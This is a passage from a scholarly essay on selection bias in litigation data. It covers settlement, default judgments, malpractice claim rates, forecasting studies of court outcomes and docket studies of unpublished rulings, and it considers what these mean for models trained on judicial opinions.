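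The merit of a claim only partly explains who stays out of court. Just 11 percent of people with a problem thought of it as legal when it began. One in seven of those who had not used a court had considered doing so but decided against it, most often because of the cost of a lawyer, the stress or the court fees. The kind of problem also made a large difference. Among people with a relationship breakdown, 38 percent used a formal process, while 70 percent of those with a consumer problem went no further than self-help, such as searching the internet or asking friends.

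These patterns seem to hold in other countries. The Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner's *New Vision for a New Future* (2025), a pilot survey in Australia, confirmed the main patterns of earlier surveys of legal problems. *Kritzer on Complaining & Claiming*, a post on the law blog Indisputably, summarizes research by Herbert Kritzer, who found that people with similar kinds of problem claim, hire lawyers and go to court at much the same rates in different countries. So a corpus drawn from several countries would probably still have too many cases about family breakdown and too few about faulty merchandise.

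People now take some of these undecided problems to language models. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI for advice* (2026) describes a survey of 3,287 people across the United Kingdom. Of these, 1,428 had experienced a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of them had discussed it with an AI chatbot. If those disputes follow the usual pattern, few will reach a judge. A model that had learned its norms from judicial opinions would then be advising people whose problems are mostly of the kinds that opinions leave out.

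### Negligence without claims, and claims without negligence

A household survey can show which kinds of grievance reach court, but not whether the grievances were justified. Miller and Sarat could not tell which of their respondents would have won. To find out whether claims follow wrongdoing, researchers need to identify the wrongs independently of the complaints.

Reviewers for the Harvard Medical Practice Study examined the records of more than 30,000 randomly chosen hospital stays in New York State in 1984. Brennan, Leape and Laird (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, reported that medical care had injured the patient in 3.7 percent of stays, and that negligence caused 27 percent of those injuries. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, then matched the patients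 with statewide data on malpractice claims.

The reviewers identified 280 patients injured by negligence, eight of whom had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, Localio and colleagues estimated that 1.53 percent of such patients filed claims, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 3.2 percent.

Statewide totals alone would overstate the share of negligently injured patients who filed claims, because most of the claims in the sample concerned care that did not meet the study's definition of a negligent injury. The researchers estimated that negligence injured 27,179 patients that year, and patients filed 3,570 claims, a ratio of 13 percent. The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* points out that the reviewers found no evidence of medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims. The company insures doctors against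 malpractice suits and so has an interest in the point, but the figure is consistent with the study's own account.

The reviewers worked from medical charts, which can omit things, and eight claims is a small number. But even if the reviewers were wrong about half of the 280 patients, and all eight claimants were in the other half, the unweighted rate would still be below 6 percent. The study covers only one state in one year, and patients often can't tell whether an injury was avoidable, whereas a tenant with no heating can name the problem more easily.

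A learner that assumed a practice was acceptable because no one had sued over it would approve of nearly all the negligence in these hospitals. It would also wrongly condemn many doctors if it took a claim as a sign of negligence.

### Judgments without an argument

A court may decide a suit without hearing any argument. If a defendant does not respond to the complaint or fails to appear, the plaintiff can usually obtain a default judgment. The judge may check the paperwork, but nobody contests the facts, and the judge rarely has reason to write an opinion. American state courts handle great numbers of debt and eviction suits, and many of the defendants never take part.

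Taiwan's unusually complete court records show how large this category can be. *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard 2018) uses administrative data on civil suits that ended between 2010 and 2015. Roughly 70 percent of suits over loans ended in a default judgment, compared with about 17 percent of other suits. Loan suits made up 44 percent of the non-commercial private-law cases filed in 2015. Judges decided 39,334 of these loan suits and gave the lender everything it asked for in 90 percent of them. Most plaintiffs in debt cases were companies suing individuals.

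In the 1984 model, clear cases settle because both sides can see who would win. Chang and Hubbard say that a typical debt case often goes to judgment even though there is little or no doubt about whether the debt exists or how much the borrower owes. This is probably because a borrower with no money has nothing to offer in a settlement, while the lender may need a court order to collect from future wages. So the cases that courts decide need not be close, and debt cases, a common type of lawsuit, usually aren't.

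The opinions in such a field give a different impression from the docket. If 700 of 1,000 borrowers lose by default, any reasoned opinion must come from the other 300 cases, in which someone turned up, perhaps to say that the lender had the wrong person or amount. A model trained on those opinions would learn to predict that borrowers have a defense. Defaults can also hide cases in which the absent party was right. A tenant who withheld rent because the landlord never repaired the boiler may have a good defense to an eviction suit, but no judge will consider it if she doesn't appear. Whether people appear in court probably depends more on money, time and fear than on the merits.

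### How many lawsuits settle

Priest and Klein's settlement rate of 99 percent was too high, partly because it counted defaults and cases decided on motions as settlements. Klerman and Lee's 2025 review puts the American rate at about two-thirds. Of 100 lawsuits, one reaches trial, about 67 settle, and the remaining 32 or so end in some other way, such as a dismissal, summary judgment or default, or because the plaintiff gives up. This last group includes cases decided on motions, so much of the reasoned text that trial courts produce comes from cases that Priest and Klein counted as settled.

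These rates are shares of lawsuits, which are a small share of disputes. If two-thirds of the lawsuits in Miller and Sarat's figures settled, about 17 of every 1,000 grievances would become lawsuits that ended without a settlement. If 1 percent of the lawsuits went to trial, there would be one trial for every 2,000 grievances. These estimates are rough, because the court figures include suits between businesses and the household survey does not.

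Outside the United States, the settlement rate is often 20 percent or lower. It was 24 percent in Chang and Hubbard's main sample of 476,709 Taiwanese cases, but that may be too high because they counted every withdrawal by a plaintiff as a settlement. Some plaintiffs withdraw because they have made a private deal, but others do so because they realize they would lose. "Trial" also has a different meaning in Taiwan, where judges meet the parties every few weeks rather than at one concentrated hearing, so the whole lawsuit can count as the trial.

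Nobody has a settled explanation for the gap. Taiwan has no broad discovery, and only about a quarter of the litigants in the sample had a lawyer. But a shortage of lawyers is probably not the main cause, because Taiwanese cases with lawyers on both sides did not settle more often, unlike such cases in the United States.

The gap means that settlement filters American cases much more heavily than Taiwanese ones. A set of Taiwanese judgments should be closer to a cross-section of the suits people file there, though it would still miss every problem that never became a suit. A corpus that combines countries therefore mixes cases that were selected to different degrees, and a learner can't tell from the wording of a judgment how many similar disputes settled.

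### Settled and tried disputes side by side

The most direct way to test for selection is to judge settled and tried disputes by the same standard. Researchers seldom can, because settlements leave few records. Klerman and Lee regard a 2007 study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello as perhaps the best attempt. Studdert and Mello had experts read the files of settled and tried medical malpractice claims and decide whether each involved a medical error. Trials resolved 10 percent of the claims that involved an error and 23 percent of those that did not.

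If 1,000 claims were evenly divided between the two kinds, these rates would produce 50 trials over real errors and 115 over care without error. Errors would account for half of the claims but only 30 percent of the trials, which means that doctors who did nothing wrong are overrepresented at trial.

The experts' finding of an error differs from a court's finding of liability, and it doesn't measure how close a case was. A claim without an error might be hopeless, or it might be one that a jury could easily misjudge. Klerman and Lee describe the result as showing that parties settle claims with merit more often, but some of the weaker claims that never reached trial were probably dropped without payment rather than settled. The study also can't identify the cause of the pattern, since unequal stakes and private information would each lead doctors to win most of their trials.

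Daniel Klerman found rarer evidence in thirteenth-century England, where victims of crime often brought their own prosecutions. Early in the century the parties could settle these cases, but later the judges stopped respecting settlements and asked a jury for a verdict anyway. For a time this must have surprised people who had settled believing the matter was over. Verdicts from that period show how settled cases would have ended if the parties had fought them, information that modern records lack.

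Guilty rates differed greatly between litigated and settled cases, but it is uncertain which group had the higher rate. Klerman and Lee report a guilty rate of 82 percent in litigated cases and 37 percent in settled ones, but they later list the study among those that found low win rates for the prosecuting side at trial. Chang and Hubbard also describe the study as support for the prediction that defendants, who had more at stake because most fines went to the state, win more often in cases that don't settle. A guilty rate of 82 percent fits neither description, so Klerman and Lee may have reversed the two numbers. If they did, the medieval cases resemble the malpractice claims, with the innocent more likely to litigate; otherwise, they show the opposite pattern.

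The main evidence against selection comes from New York City. Lawyers there who work for a share of the proceeds must file confidential closing statements, which record settlements as well as trial awards. Eric Helland, Klerman and Lee multiplied the awards by plaintiffs' overall chance of winning, to account for those who got nothing. The resulting values had almost the same average and spread as the settlements. This finding led them to build a model without selection bias.

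The New York data concern the value of cases, which is narrower than their merits. Suppose plaintiffs win 40 percent of trials and the average award is $100,000, so a trial is worth $40,000 on average. Settlements that also average $40,000 might come from similar disputes, or equally from stronger claims over smaller injuries, in which the plaintiff had an 80 percent chance of winning $50,000. The data are therefore good evidence that parties there did not choose between settlement and trial according to a case's value, but weak evidence that they did not choose according to its strength.

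Leandra Lederman found that US Tax Court cases were more likely to go to trial when more money was at stake. In the Taiwanese data, the relationship was similar but small. Outside debt cases, doubling the amount claimed was associated with a settlement rate about one percentage point lower. This fits the 1984 condition for trial, since most Taiwanese lawyers charge a flat fee, which is a smaller fraction of a larger claim. In research based on face-to-face surveys in Taiwan, however, out-of-court settlement rates were highest at medium stakes.

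Klerman and Lee conclude that nearly all the evidence shows some selection, which seems right. But these comparisons do not support a single rule about which cases reach trial. Malpractice trials underrepresent real errors, Tax Court trials overrepresent large sums, and the New York trials appear to have had a roughly representative mix of values. To correct for selection in a particular field, a researcher would need evidence from that field.

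### Clues in the pattern of wins

Most researchers have no information on settled disputes, so they must look for signs of selection among the decided ones. The simplest approach is to check whether plaintiffs win half of their trials. Nearly every study that checked found that they do not. In Japanese suits over fatal car crashes, for example, plaintiffs won about 80 percent. Such results are a weak test of the 1984 model, which predicts one half only when the two sides have equal stakes and make very small forecasting errors.

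A better test uses variation in how often cases go to trial. If selection pushes win rates toward one half, its effect should be strongest where few cases are tried. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, compared trial rates and plaintiff win rates across judges and types of case in the US federal courts. Plaintiffs won close to half of the trials where only about one case in ten was tried, but their win rate was often far from half where trials were common.

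Waldfogel also used these patterns to estimate what each side had at stake. Plaintiffs appeared to have more at stake in contract and property cases, and defendants in tort cases. If so, selection tilts the results of contract trials toward plaintiffs and those of tort trials toward defendants. A learner who compared the two fields might conclude that the law was more favorable to buyers suing over a broken contract than to injured pedestrians, when part of the difference came from which disputes had settled.

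Estimates like these assume that the model is correct, and a good fit is weaker evidence for the model because Gelbach proved that a flexible version can fit almost any win rate. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, reduced this problem by collecting separate evidence on the decision standard, the parties' uncertainty and the balance of stakes, then comparing it with the values the model needed to reproduce the trial and win rates. The evidence matched these values for four of the six types of case. The results for the other two types made sense if plaintiffs were less certain than defendants about their chances, an assumption that brings the model closer to the theories of private information.

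Taiwan is a harder test because trials are never rare there. Chang and Hubbard sorted their cases into several hundred groups by court, procedure and subject. Groups with more settlements had win rates closer to one half, but the relation was weak. Outside debt cases, a settlement rate ten percentage points higher went with a win rate only about one point closer to 50 percent, and for claims above $75,000 there was no clear relation. Plaintiffs in Taiwan usually win, but Chang and Hubbard also cite a study of suits against Chinese government agencies, where plaintiffs usually win less than half of the decided cases. Win rates there also moved toward one half where fewer cases went to a decision.

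Chang and Hubbard read their results as evidence that cases go to trial because the parties honestly disagree, rather than because one side has private information. If private information were the cause, win rates should move away from one half as settlements increase. They also directly compared tort cases, in which defendants probably know more, with contract, trademark and labor cases. Tort win rates were further from one half, as the private-information theory implies, but the result reversed when they counted a partial victory as half a win, so the comparison is inconclusive.

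Some apparent effects of settlement may come from the decision to sue. In Taiwan's trial courts, plaintiffs won most of the small claims and a lower share of the large ones. Klerman suggested to Chang and Hubbard that the cost of suing could explain this. If a lawsuit costs $2,000, a person with a $5,000 claim should sue only if she has at least a 40 percent chance of winning, while a person with a $100,000 claim needs only a 2 percent chance. Small claims that reach court are therefore strong ones, even if nobody settles. The same reasoning should apply to appeals, but on appeal the win rate rose with the amount at stake, and Chang and Hubbard have no explanation for this.

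People also misjudge their chances, which sends some clear cases to court. In bargaining experiments by George Loewenstein and colleagues, people's estimates of what a case was worth leaned toward their own side, and the size of this bias strongly predicted failure to settle. The 1984 model assumes errors that average out to zero, which lead to trial mostly in cases near the decision standard, but a litigant who is persistently too optimistic can take a hopeless case to judgment.

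Peter Siegelman and John Donohue found signs that weak cases reach trial in American employment discrimination litigation. They reasoned that workers who lose their jobs in a recession have more trouble finding new ones, so more of them will sue, including some with poor claims. Plaintiffs won a smaller share of trials during recessions, whereas the share would have stayed the same if settlement had fully offset the change in the suits filed. Siegelman and Donohue inferred that the extra claims were weak but did not measure their strength, and judges or jurors might also treat employers more gently in hard times. But if their account is correct, employers would win more of the verdicts in a recession even though neither the law nor their behavior had changed.

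## Votes, judges' ratings and forecasts: how many court cases are hard

Win rates do not show how many clear cases reach a judge. Many judges say that only about a tenth of their cases are hard, in the sense that existing law does not determine the result. The Priest–Klein model implies that courts should see mostly hard cases, because the parties should settle the easy ones.

How a learner should read the case law depends on how many decisions are hard. If nine in ten are easy, the typical opinion applies a known rule to facts that clearly satisfy or violate it, and a shopkeeper could read a few to see what plain carelessness looks like. If most are hard, most opinions deal with facts close to the decision standard, so they would give a good idea of where the standard lies but include few plain violations.

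Both claims are open to doubt. Judges are supposed to apply the law impartially, so a judge who calls many cases hard comes close to admitting that judges make law. The economists' claim depends on assumptions about bargaining. Researchers have looked for better evidence in judges' votes, people's ratings of difficulty and forecasts of how cases will end.

### Disagreement among judges

Dissents are a poor measure of how many cases are hard. Judges on a panel may go along with a colleague to save time, so a unanimous vote doesn't prove that a case was easy, and a lone dissenter in an easy case may be wrong. Joshua Fischman, a legal scholar, argued in 2021 that neither dissent rates nor voting gaps between Democratic and Republican appointees directly measure the share of easy cases.

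Fischman's own method assumes only that reasonable judges do not disagree in easy cases. If judges disagree, either the case was hard or somebody made a clear error. Voting data can't show which, but they limit the possible combinations of hard cases and clear errors.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a court assigns similar asylum appeals at random to two judges, and one rules for the applicant in 50 percent of them and the other in 10 percent. Let h be the share of cases that are hard, and let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of each judge's decisions that are clear errors. In easy cases only errors can separate the two judges. In hard cases they may differ every time. So

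gap between the judges' rates ≤ h + e₁ + e₂

The gap here is 40 percentage points. If the two judges err equally often, it could be that 40 percent of the cases are hard and neither judge errs, that 20 percent are hard and each judge errs in 10 percent of decisions, or that no case is hard and each judge errs in 20 percent. It cannot be that 10 percent of cases are hard and each judge errs in 5 percent, because the gap would then be at most 20 points.

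Fischman applied the method to asylum appeals in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judges disagreed so widely that the share of hard cases, the share of clear errors or both must be high. By contrast, votes in labor and environmental cases in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, were consistent with 90 percent of cases being easy and 1 percent of decisions being clear errors.

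The Washington result is consistent with the judges' claim but doesn't prove it. Judges can agree in a hard case because they share a background or outlook, and the method can't detect that. The asylum result is firmer, because disagreement on that scale needs an explanation. Either the cases were hard and similar facts received opposite but defensible results, or the judges erred and some of the results were wrong. Both explanations pose a problem for a learner. In either case, the figure of one tenth may not hold for every field of law.

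### What it means to find a case difficult

When judges estimate how many of their cases are hard, they presumably rely on how difficult the cases felt. In two studies from 2026, one of laypeople and one of judges, Brian Sheppard, Michael Coenen and Andrew Moshirnia compared people's ratings of a case's difficulty with how the votes in that case divided.

The larger a majority was, the easier its members found the case, and the smaller a minority was, the harder its members found it. A feeling of difficulty therefore doesn't always mean that a case is close. Someone who struggles with a case may instead hold a view that nearly everybody else would reject, as the lone dissenter in a nine-to-one split does.

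This makes the judges' figure of one tenth hard to interpret. A judge who usually votes with a large majority will find most cases easy, and will be right that colleagues agree. But that impression reflects the judges' agreement, which could have causes other than the clarity of the law. The difference matters in practice because judges must sometimes decide whether a violation was "clearly established" or whether a text is unambiguous. Two judges who disagree about the answer may also disagree about whether the question was easy.

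### Forecasts from the files of 102,721 cases

Votes and ratings come from decided cases, mostly appeals. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary lawsuits, including those that settle. It measures how well a statistical model could forecast the result while a case was still pending. The study used a random sample of 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 American states, with 835,190 filings and orders. The plaintiff lost 44 percent of the cases and won 22 percent, and the other 34 percent settled.

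A language model answered a fixed set of questions about each document and summarized it. The researchers turned the results into 98 features. Some were basic facts, such as the area of law, the kinds of party and the status of any motion. Others covered the outcomes of the most similar earlier cases or the track records of the judge and law firms. A second model, built from decision trees, estimated the chances of a win, a loss and a settlement at every document in the case. Its inputs excluded the filing that recorded the result and everything from that date on. The researchers trained this model on the earliest 80 percent of cases and tested it on the rest.

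The outcome the model rated most likely was correct for 61 percent of the test documents. Always guessing settlement would have been correct for 45 percent, the share that came from settled cases. When the model gave a plaintiff's win a probability above 90 percent, it was right 97 percent of the time, and when it was equally confident of a loss, it was right 95 percent of the time. But it made forecasts this confident for only about one document in twenty.

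That is far from nine easy cases in ten, partly because the model had more to predict. A judge calls a case easy after hearing the evidence, when only the law remains to be applied. The model also had to forecast the evidence and whether the parties would settle. Lera and colleagues therefore treat the share of near-certain cases as a lower bound on the share that are legally easy.

Counting documents instead of cases probably lowers the share of easy cases further. If half of all lawsuits are easy and produce two documents each, while the other half are hard and produce twelve each, easy lawsuits supply only 14 percent of the documents. Likewise, in any training corpus that includes court filings, most of the filings come from long cases.

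Long cases do seem to be the harder ones. Lera and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

where the three p's are the probabilities of a win, a loss and a settlement. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. A forecast of 70, 20 and 10 percent has an entropy of 0.80. The average rose from about 0.77 for the earliest documents in a case to about 0.88 for the latest, as if cases became harder to forecast over time. When the researchers compared cases of the same final length, the rise disappeared, and the average stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84. The cases that would last longest were already harder to forecast at the first filing, and as the easier ones ended, the hard ones made up more of what remained.

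So filtering like that in the Priest–Klein model happens at every stage of a lawsuit, well before anyone chooses between settlement and trial. Rulings late in a case are more likely to concern disputes that were uncertain from the start. Surprisingly, the extra filings did not sharpen the forecasts on average, although the parties may have learned things that never entered the public file.

Lera and colleagues compared a model that used only basic features with a full model that had more information about the facts, similar cases, judges and lawyers. The extra information helped mainly where the result was already fairly clear. Among the most predictable documents, the two models rarely disagreed, and when they did, the full model was right 90 percent of the time and the basic one 2 percent. Among the least predictable documents, the extra information gave no advantage. Perhaps the law leaves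 those cases open, or perhaps they depend on something outside the file, such as whether a witness is believable, but these data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Injury and other tort cases were the easiest to forecast, and business, intellectual property and property disputes were the hardest. Cases in state courts were more predictable than those in federal courts, and cases between individuals were more predictable than those involving companies. Waldfogel, using trial and win rates, had instead estimated more uncertainty in torts than in contract or property cases. Both findings can be right, because Waldfogel estimated the parties' own uncertainty in cases that reached trial, while Lera and colleagues forecast all filed cases from the public record. If so, most tort lawsuits would be routine and the few that go to trial would not be, which is what a strong selection effect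 would produce.

### Why clear cases reach judgment

Lera and colleagues found that cases with low to intermediate uncertainty settled most often, whereas the 1984 model predicts that the clearest cases do. More than half of the documents in that range came from cases that settled, compared with about a quarter of the most predictable documents and about a third of the least predictable.

The model explains the fall at the uncertain end, where parties can easily form conflicting expectations, but not the low rate at the clear end. Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases end in a judgment because one side never seriously litigates. A defendant who is almost sure to lose may default, as most borrowers did in Taiwan's loan suits. A plaintiff with almost no chance, such as a man who sues the wrong shop over his fall, may refuse to drop the claim, and the shop can ask the judge to dismiss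 it instead of paying him anything. Bargaining models assume that both parties are prepared to litigate, but when only one is, a judgment can be the cheapest way to end the case.

This account resolves some of the conflict between judges and economists. A court can decide many easy cases even if the parties settle most of the easy disputes that both sides would have contested. But the easy cases that end in default judgments give a learner little to read.

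The way Lera and colleagues measured outcomes weakens the evidence from the forecasts. They used the final disposition in the filings, so a settlement that appears only as a dismissal, as many do, counts as a loss for the plaintiff. If the true settlement rate in this sample were close to the two thirds that other researchers have estimated for American lawsuits, about three quarters of the recorded losses would be settlements. The rate may well be lower, since the sample includes many routine state cases, but some of the "clear losses" that seemed to end in adjudication were probably settlements. The error should matter less for default judgments, which the plaintiff wins.

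The other problem is that the entropy includes the chance of settlement, so it mixes uncertainty about who would win with uncertainty about whether the parties will settle. For example, a case with a 2 percent chance of a win for the plaintiff, a 48 percent chance of a loss and a 50 percent chance of settlement has a middling entropy of 0.78. Yet it looks like an easy case in law, because the plaintiff would lose 96 percent of the time if it went to judgment.

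Part of the peak also results from how entropy is calculated. At maximum entropy, a forecast gives each outcome one chance in three, so if the forecasts are accurate, about a third of those cases must settle, whatever the parties believe. Near zero entropy, most forecasts are of a win or a loss, because the model can seldom predict a settlement with near certainty. Lera and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanations hypotheses. They propose measuring only the uncertainty between a win and a loss, and separating defaults, dismissals, summary judgments and trials. Until someone does this, court records of defaults are better evidence than the shape of this curve that clear cases often go uncontested.

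### Forecast probabilities as a test of the theory

Forecasts still have an advantage over the win rates that economists used for decades, because they can help show how many cases were close. Suppose plaintiffs win 50 of 100 trials. Every trial may have been a toss-up, as the Priest–Klein model implies for parties who forecast well and have equal stakes, or 50 plaintiffs may have been certain to win and the other 50 certain to lose. If a forecaster gave each case a probability in advance, the probabilities would cluster near one half in the first situation and near zero and one in the second.

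This works only if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) used this approach on the United States Supreme Court. He trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model from 2024, on the briefs, lower-court decisions, oral arguments and votes from terms beginning in 2010 through 2023. He then had it forecast the 56 cases of the next term, using only material available by the end of oral argument.

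The model forecast 82 percent of the 56 cases correctly. The Court reversed the lower court in 73 percent of them, so guessing "reverse" every time would have been right in five fewer cases. A website that pools people's forecasts was right 76 percent of the time.

Stiglitz was more interested in the forecast probabilities of reversal. They averaged 0.65, most were fairly near the middle of the range, and very few cases looked like sure losers for either side. He takes this as broad support for the Priest–Klein hypothesis and attributes the upward shift to the justices choosing their own cases, since they tend to take ones they want to reverse.

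The support is weaker than it looks, because the justices' choice of cases could produce the whole pattern. They look for unresolved questions, so the Court would hear mostly uncertain cases even if no litigant ever settled. To isolate the effect of settlement, a researcher would need to compare these forecasts with forecasts for similar disputes that settled. Stiglitz points out that probabilities, unlike win rates, make this comparison possible in principle, but he hasn't made it.

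A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing little about the cases. Someone who gave every case in that term a 73 percent chance of reversal would have been perfectly calibrated overall, but would have identified no sure losers. The cases would have seemed uncertain only because the forecaster had not read them. Stiglitz's model was clearly more informative than that, but its forecasts may have been too cautious. The Court reversed more often than the average forecast implied, and every forecast made with at least 75 percent confidence was correct.

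In the same article, Stiglitz retrained the model without the oral arguments, and its accuracy on the same 56 cases fell from 82 to 71 percent, slightly below the result of always guessing "reverse". Measured difficulty therefore depends on the information used to make the forecast. Parties usually have to decide whether to settle before the justices ask any questions, so the less accurate forecasts, made without the oral arguments, are closer to the ones the theory is about.

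### Unpredictable, unsettled and divisive cases

People call cases hard for largely unrelated reasons. *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani 2021) distinguishes cases that involve special hardship, cases that are important, and cases close to the legal line. A family that loses its home under a clear rule has a hard case only in the first sense. Selection models concern closeness to the legal line, but the evidence about it comes from forecasts and votes, which don't measure closeness itself.

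A case is hard to forecast when the available information leaves the result in doubt, and hard in law when the legal sources leave more than one result open. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way a rule that works smoothly in ordinary cases becomes indeterminate at some point. An injury claim can be easy in law but hard to forecast if the result depends on which of two witnesses the jury believes.

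Cases that divide the justices politically can still be easy to predict. In Stiglitz's test term, the model correctly forecast 89 percent of the cases decided by six votes to three, at least as high a share as for unanimous cases. Many of these divided the six conservative justices from the three liberals, including a dispute over whether religious parents could withdraw their children from lessons with LGBT themes. The model also got 90 percent of the cases right in June, when the Court usually issues its most controversial decisions. It got only 60 percent right where the vote was seven to two. The website's human forecasters had nearly the same pattern, so the difficulty was probably not peculiar to the model. However, there were only nine or ten cases in each of the six-to-three and seven-to-two groups.

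*Thompson v. United States* shows why justices' votes can be hard to predict even when they agree. A man had made misleading statements to a federal banking agency, and the Court held that a law against "false" statements did not cover statements that were misleading but not false. The model predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, probably because they tend to be skeptical of criminal defendants, but both voted to reverse. Stiglitz suggests that their commitment to the wording of statutes outweighed that skepticism. The case might have been easier for a reader who started from the text than for a model that had learned the justices' habits.

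Stiglitz proposes using predictability to find fields where the law gives people poor guidance. Criminal procedure seemed to be one in his test term, because the model correctly forecast only 6 of its 10 cases, compared with 11 of 12 about judicial power. But he also notes that this could be a selection effect, because criminal defendants may bring more of the doubtful questions in their field to court, which would make the law there look vaguer than it is. A person facing prison has good reason to try any argument with some chance of success, while a company in a contract dispute would probably settle or give up. He replies that people need more predictable law where the stakes are higher, so the field may still fall short of what they need. That is a fair point about what the law should provide, but it doesn't show how clear the criminal rules are in the cases that never reach the Court.

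The six-to-three cases are the most misleading of these for a model that learns norms from opinions. The model could forecast them very well by learning which justices usually vote together, while learning little about what conduct the law permits.

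## Docket studies: which decisions are published

A learner can learn from a ruling only if it leaves a text that the learner can find, and most rulings don't. To find out which do, researchers take a set of cases and list every ruling on their dockets. They then look for each ruling in the printed law reports, in commercial databases such as Westlaw and Lexis, and on the courts' free websites. A ruling missing from all of these is still on the docket. Anyone can read American federal court dockets through an online system called PACER, but it charges fees and users can't search the text of rulings.

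Siegelman and Donohue (1990), in *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, compared published and unpublished employment discrimination cases. Most docket studies cover federal courts. Freilich (2025), in *Law as a Lamppost*, points out that federal records are easier to get than state ones, so the rules about which court may hear a case also affect which disputes researchers can count. Trade secret suits, for instance, were hard to study until a federal law brought them into federal court. A suit over the fall on the icy pavement would normally go to a state court, so suits like it are scarce in these datasets.

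### Orders without opinions

Hoffman, Izenman and Lidicker (2007), in *Docketology, District Courts, and Doctrine*, took about 250 cases filed in 2003 from each of four federal trial courts, in Maryland, New York, Pennsylvania and California. After removing corrupted entries, they had 980 cases, in which judges had acted 5,736 times. They called a ruling an opinion if it was on Westlaw or Lexis, and an order if it wasn't. Only 178 rulings, or 3 percent, were opinions.

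Most of the rulings without opinions needed no explanation. Judges were setting dates, approving settlements or sending the parties to mediation in 81 percent of the rulings, and about half of the cases contained no other kind of ruling. Even when judges applied law to facts, they wrote an opinion only about one time in six.

Whether a judge wrote an opinion depended heavily on the stage of the lawsuit. Rulings on discovery and other case management were a third of the substantive rulings but 24 percent of the opinions. Rulings that usually end a case, such as summary judgments, were a quarter of the rulings but 42 percent of the opinions. These figures imply that judges wrote an opinion for about 12 percent of case management rulings and 27 percent of rulings that usually end a case. With other factors held equal, Hoffman and his co-authors estimated that a judge was three times as likely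 to write an opinion on a summary judgment motion as on a discovery motion.

In a model that accounted for the grouping of rulings by case and court, how much judges wrote depended on the stage of the suit, the court and the type of case. Judges wrote more in commercial cases and in cases that a party later appealed, and less in prisoner and tort cases. Effects of judges' experience and demographics, and of the number and wealth of the lawyers, also appeared in an ordinary regression on the same data, but they disappeared in the grouped model. The ordinary regression treated every ruling as independent, although rulings in one case share the same lawyers and cases in one court share its habits.

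Hoffman and colleagues suspect that trial judges write opinions to avoid being reversed. Appeals courts seldom review discovery orders, because the parties usually have to wait until the case is over to appeal them. A party who loses on summary judgment, however, can normally appeal at once. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because cases that are appealed may also be harder or more bitterly fought. If the explanation is right, trial judges choose which decisions to explain partly for reasons unrelated to how close or novel the question is. For example, a dispute over whether the shopkeeper must hand over his camera footage could be very close and still produce no opinion.

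It could also lead to selection on outcome. Granting summary judgment ends the case and makes an appeal more likely, while denying it sends the parties toward a trial or a settlement. Judges worried about reversal would therefore explain grants more often than denials. Defendants probably file most of these motions, so they would win more often in the published opinions than in the full set of rulings. The study cannot confirm this because its three categories of ruling do not separate grants from denials.

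Courts differed even more than stages did. The Pennsylvania court produced 92 opinions in 237 cases and the California court 20 in 248, nearly a fivefold difference in the rate. Such uneven publication harms a learner only if the courts also differ in the disputes they hear or how they decide them. Individual judges also vary in how many opinions they publish. *Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, cites a 1999 study by Stidham and Carp of the trial opinions printed in the Federal Supplement between 1933 and 1995, which found that 25 of 1,589 judges had each written more than 200.

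Part of the variation comes from how judges label their rulings. Since the E-Government Act of 2002, federal courts have had to post their written opinions online, and the courts' policy-making body defines an opinion as a document that gives "a reasoned explanation" for a decision. The judge decides whether a ruling qualifies, and the databases collect the rulings that do. Hoffman and his co-authors saw "orders" that cited case law over several pages and "opinions" of a few paragraphs. The figure of 3 percent therefore understates how often judges give reasons. The count also depends on the database, since 40 of the 178 opinions were on Westlaw but not on Lexis.

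### Different sources, different answers

In *Measuring Selection Bias in Publicly Available Judicial Opinions*, Reinert (2019) examined whether the opinions on Westlaw and Lexis are representative of all rulings on motions to dismiss. The databases overrepresented certain kinds of decision, certain districts and certain types of case. Reinert adds that this skew may reinforce itself, because lawyers argue from the opinions they can find and judges respond to those arguments.

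Boyd, Kim and Schlanger (2020), in *Mapping the Iceberg*, tested whether such a skew changes what a researcher would conclude. They compared what published opinions, everything on Westlaw or Lexis, and the dockets on PACER show about litigation by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination. The number of cases and motions they found varied enormously with the source. The choice of source could also change estimates of how often litigants succeed and of whether judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents behave differently.

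This is a bigger problem for a learner than the small number of opinions. A model that read only the published ones could misjudge how often discrimination claims succeed, and more opinions from the same source would make it more confident without correcting the error. The size of the error probably differs for workers who sue on their own, since the commission is a repeat player with its own lawyers. Boyd and colleagues conclude that researchers will often need the docket sheets to describe trial courts accurately.

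### The official test for publication

In the federal courts of appeals, "published" is a formal label. A published opinion binds later panels of the same court and the trial courts below it, and an unpublished one does not. Varsava (2024), in *Opinion Authorship and Precedential Status*, calls the word "unpublished" a bit of a misnomer, because legal databases carry many of these rulings and a printed series collected them from 2001 to 2021. Some courts also use other names for them, such as "summary orders" in the Second Circuit and "memoranda" in the Ninth. Sorting a corpus by searching for the word "unpublished" would therefore miss many of them.

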